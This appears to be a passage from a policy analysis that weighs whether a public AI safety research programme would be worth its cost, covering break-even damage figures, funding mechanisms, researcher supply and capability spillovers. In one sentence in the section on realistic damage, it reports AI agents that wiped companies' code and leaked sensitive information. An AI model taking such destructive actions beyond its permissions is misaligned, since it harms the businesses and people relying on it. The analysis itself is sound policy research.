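These calculations treat a dollar saved in ten years as equal to a dollar spent today. If the government spends the $10 billion at the start, and the savings begin five years later and last for ten years, the research would have to prevent 4% of the $50 billion instead of 2%. This assumes a discount rate of 7% a year, as in NIST's study of AES. But if the damage starts at $50 billion and grows by 20% a year as companies use AI for more things, preventing about 0.8% would be enough before discounting.

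We should also count only the savings that wouldn't have happened without the programme. As with encryption and airbag sensors, public grants may only bring discoveries forward. If companies would have made the same discoveries two years later, only two years of savings count. The programme would then have to prevent 10% of the damage in each of those years to be worth its cost.

Smaller programmes have much less to prove. At $50 billion of damage a year, Carchidi's $300 million would have to prevent 0.6% of it, the larger CAISI 0.17% and the FAS fellowship 0.08%. (CAISI's tests prevent nothing unless a company or an agency acts on the results.)

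A large programme can also break even overall while wasting most of its money. For example, the first $1 billion might pay for the best projects and prevent 1.5% of the damage, while the next $9 billion prevents only another 0.5%. Over ten years, the first $1 billion would save $7.5 billion and the rest would save $2.5 billion. The programme would break even, but the last $9 billion would lose $6.5 billion. This is a good reason to increase funding in stages and check what each stage produces.

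Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that each extra dollar of non-defence research capital adds around $1.50 to output every year. Even if the true figure is a fraction of that, safety research would have to return much more than its cost to justify taking money from an average NSF or NIH grant. A smaller return would justify a programme funded with new money.

### Is 2% of $50 billion realistic?

Annual damage of $50 billion would be about 0.17% of American GDP. Reaching that total would take 50 accidents costing $1 billion each, or 50,000 costing $1 million each.

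In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that accidents well short of catastrophe may become a normal cost of using AI. AI agents have already wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information. In an earlier study, Jackson and David Frelinger used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to describe plausible AI accidents that would cost from millions to billions of dollars. Their study makes a $1 billion accident believable, but it doesn't show whether to expect one or 50 a year.

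Incident counts don't settle the question either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that documented reports of AI incidents are increasing, but reports could increase even while AI was getting safer, if its use grew fast enough. Counts also give every incident the same weight, whether a chatbot was rude or a database was deleted.

On the other hand, an accident may cause harm beyond its direct damage. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told Congress in 2023 that a major AI accident could cause the US to lose its lead in the technology, much as nuclear accidents made people less willing to accept nuclear power.

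To get better numbers, Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the federal government require insurers to put a price on the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would be cheap compared with any of the research proposals. It would help most with estimating the size of the losses, since there is little history from which to estimate their frequency.

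Whether research could prevent 2% of the damage depends on what it works on and who uses it. Suppose a programme studies the kinds of failure that cause a fifth of all damage. It finds methods that prevent a fifth of those failures, and companies responsible for half of the damage adopt them. The reduction is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2%. None of these numbers is outlandish, but the result depends on all three. If the companies that adopt the methods are responsible for only a tenth of the damage, for instance because no standard or regulator gives the others a reason to, the reduction falls to 0.4%.

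Some accidents may be impossible to prevent. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine in ways that no safety device will stop. Jackson's answer is resilience, the ability to withstand accidents and recover from them. An office that can restore its files in an hour loses little when an AI agent deletes them, so spending on resilience may sometimes do more good than spending on safety research.

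The break-even figures above don't assume a catastrophe. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion disaster would add $10 billion to the expected annual damage. But that addition won't persuade anyone who rejects those odds, and it strengthens the case for the programme only if the research makes the disaster less likely.

One economic model suggests that the effect could be large. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing among customers, safety research and capabilities research. In the model, moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater to begin with. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody knows, and the model covers companies' computing rather than public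 grants. It is more useful on timing, because safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage.

### Ways to spend the money

The right way to pay for research depends on how well the funder can describe what it wants.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grants | Reviewers choose among proposals, and the agency pays in advance | Theory and other open-ended research | Slow, and reviewers may avoid unusual ideas |
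| Fast grants | A programme officer awards small sums with little outside review | Early ideas, and tests of models that have just come out | Depends on one person's judgment |
| Prizes | The funder pays whoever meets a stated goal | Problems with a clear test of success | Entrants must pay for the work first |
| Advance purchase commitments | The funder promises to buy a product that meets a specification | Technology that is close to ready but has no sure market | A bad specification buys the wrong product |
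| Focused research organizations | A full-time team works on one large project for a fixed period | Tools and datasets too big for a university laboratory | Expensive if the project turns out to be a mistake |
| Shared computing | The government gives researchers time on large computers | Experiments on large models | Helps capabilities research just as much, unless the funder restricts its use |

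FAS recommends fast grants for basic research and says an earlier NSF scheme produced transformative results in more than 10% of its projects. This is encouraging but hard to interpret without the comparable rate for ordinary grants.

FAS prefers focused research organizations and advance purchase commitments for problems with clear milestones. One of its examples is a secure computing environment for training large models, which a buyer could specify and test. A method for detecting misaligned goals would be a poor candidate for either approach, or for a prize, because researchers don't agree on what would count as success.

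Public rankings can provide some of the incentive of a prize for less money. Watney gives the example of NIST, which tests face-recognition software and publishes each company's results, giving them all a reason to improve. Watney also argues that academic AI experts will have limited influence until they have access to shared computing.

Federal agencies are already trying some of these ideas. According to FAS's *Team Science needs Teamwork*, NSF has planned a pilot called Tech Labs, at $10 million to $50 million a year, for team-based research on subjects including AI and quantum technology. A safety project could fit, but it would have to compete with projects on other subjects.

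### Are there enough researchers?

At $300,000 to $600,000 per researcher, $1 billion a year would pay for about 1,700 to 3,300 people. The 2025 count included about 620 people working full-time on technical AI safety. Foundations are also increasing their grants quickly, so a sudden, large increase in public money might mostly raise the salaries of people who already do this work.

A smaller increase would be easier to absorb. Britain's Alignment Project turned down 41 of the 101 projects it shortlisted. Funding them at its average award of £450,000 would have cost about £18 million, or $25 million. Reviewers may have had good reasons to reject some of them, and others may have found money elsewhere. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that one funder could have spent tens of millions of dollars more without accepting proposals far worse than those it chose, though it is no evidence that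 anyone could spend billions.

The other signs of demand are weaker. Many universities responded to DARPA's plans for AI Forge, but answering a request for information is much easier than running a good project. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports huge interest in a fellowship for people with policy ideas, many of whom probably couldn't run a machine-learning experiment.

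Funders can also train more researchers. If FAS's $40 million were split evenly between small grants and fellowships, and each fellow cost $100,000 a year, it would support 200 fellows at a time, about a third of the 2025 count. But a doctorate takes around five years, so the fellowships would need to start well before a $1 billion programme could use the people they train. AI systems may relieve the shortage sooner by doing more of the research, in which case a larger share of the budget should go to computing.

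### Would companies do it anyway?

Since companies already seem to pay for most AI safety research, critics can reasonably ask what a public programme would add.

An extra $1 billion a year in public funding would be a substantial addition, equal to about a quarter of the middle estimate for all safety spending in 2026. Companies also choose projects for their own reasons. CNAS (2026) expects demand for AI safety and security to rise or fall depending on how companies try to make money, so today's corporate spending may not last. FAS says that protecting AI infrastructure from attacks by foreign governments probably takes years of research, which companies may not coordinate without a clear sign that someone will buy the result.

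Another reason for public money is that companies may not publish what they find. A company that discovers a flaw in its own model can fix it quietly and leave competitors with the same problem. Stanford HAI found that developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible AI tests, and that companies became less open about their models in 2025. CNAS (2025) recommends that federal money go to research that companies have little commercial reason to prioritise or publish, which is a better rule than funding more safety work of every kind.

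Outside researchers still need access to companies' models. In FAS's proposed consortium, companies that provided access would keep the right to sell products based on the results, which gives them a reason to join. The government could use the results for its own purposes. Cooperation would still be voluntary, so a company could withdraw if researchers found something embarrassing. The agreement should therefore settle in advance who can publish what.

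Public money could also replace private money instead of adding to it. The advocacy group ARI argues that this didn't happen in biotechnology, where NIH funding led to more patents without crowding out private investment. This fits Moretti and colleagues' findings, but neither result is about safety research. A company that treats safety as a cost may let taxpayers pay for it instead.

The programme could still be worth its cost if some of its money only replaced private spending. If a quarter did, a $10 billion programme would add $7.5 billion of research, which would have to be a third more effective per dollar to prevent as much damage as $10 billion of added research would.

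### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some safety research could make the problem worse by speeding up AI development or encouraging riskier uses. Suppose a programme makes AI agents more reliable and prevents 4% of the damage. Companies then trust the agents with more dangerous jobs, which adds back 3%. The net reduction is 1%, half of what the $10 billion programme needs. A complete calculation would also count the value of the new jobs the agents do, so the programme might still be worthwhile, but more because it makes AI useful than because it makes AI safer.

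Gan's model gives this objection some support. In the model, committing computing to safety research before anyone knows how well it will work has little downside, unless the research also advances capabilities.

A public programme can reduce the risk of speeding up AI companies by choosing projects that improve safety much more than general performance. Leading companies may also spend around $100 billion a year on AI research, so another $1 billion in public funding is unlikely to speed them up much unless it leads to something as useful as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Stanford HAI reports that making a model safer can instead make it less accurate, in which case companies may be reluctant to adopt the method.

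### Can agencies spend it in time?

Both NSF and NIST have recently ended fiscal years with large sums uncommitted, which is not reassuring. If a safety method is useful only until a new kind of model replaces the old one, each year of delay loses a year of benefits, or $1 billion in the $50 billion example.

Agencies already have the legal tools to move faster, but Watney told Congress in 2023 that they often hesitate to use flexible contracts creatively unless lawmakers push them. Agencies also have too few officials who know enough about AI to choose projects quickly, and FAS's plan to hire researchers for fixed terms would help with that.

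Starting small would also help. FAS says its fellowship could begin as a pilot costing $5 million to $10 million, using money and powers NSF already has. CAISI could borrow staff from other agencies or charge them for tests, although the Institute for Progress doubts that such measures would sustain even the $26 million version.
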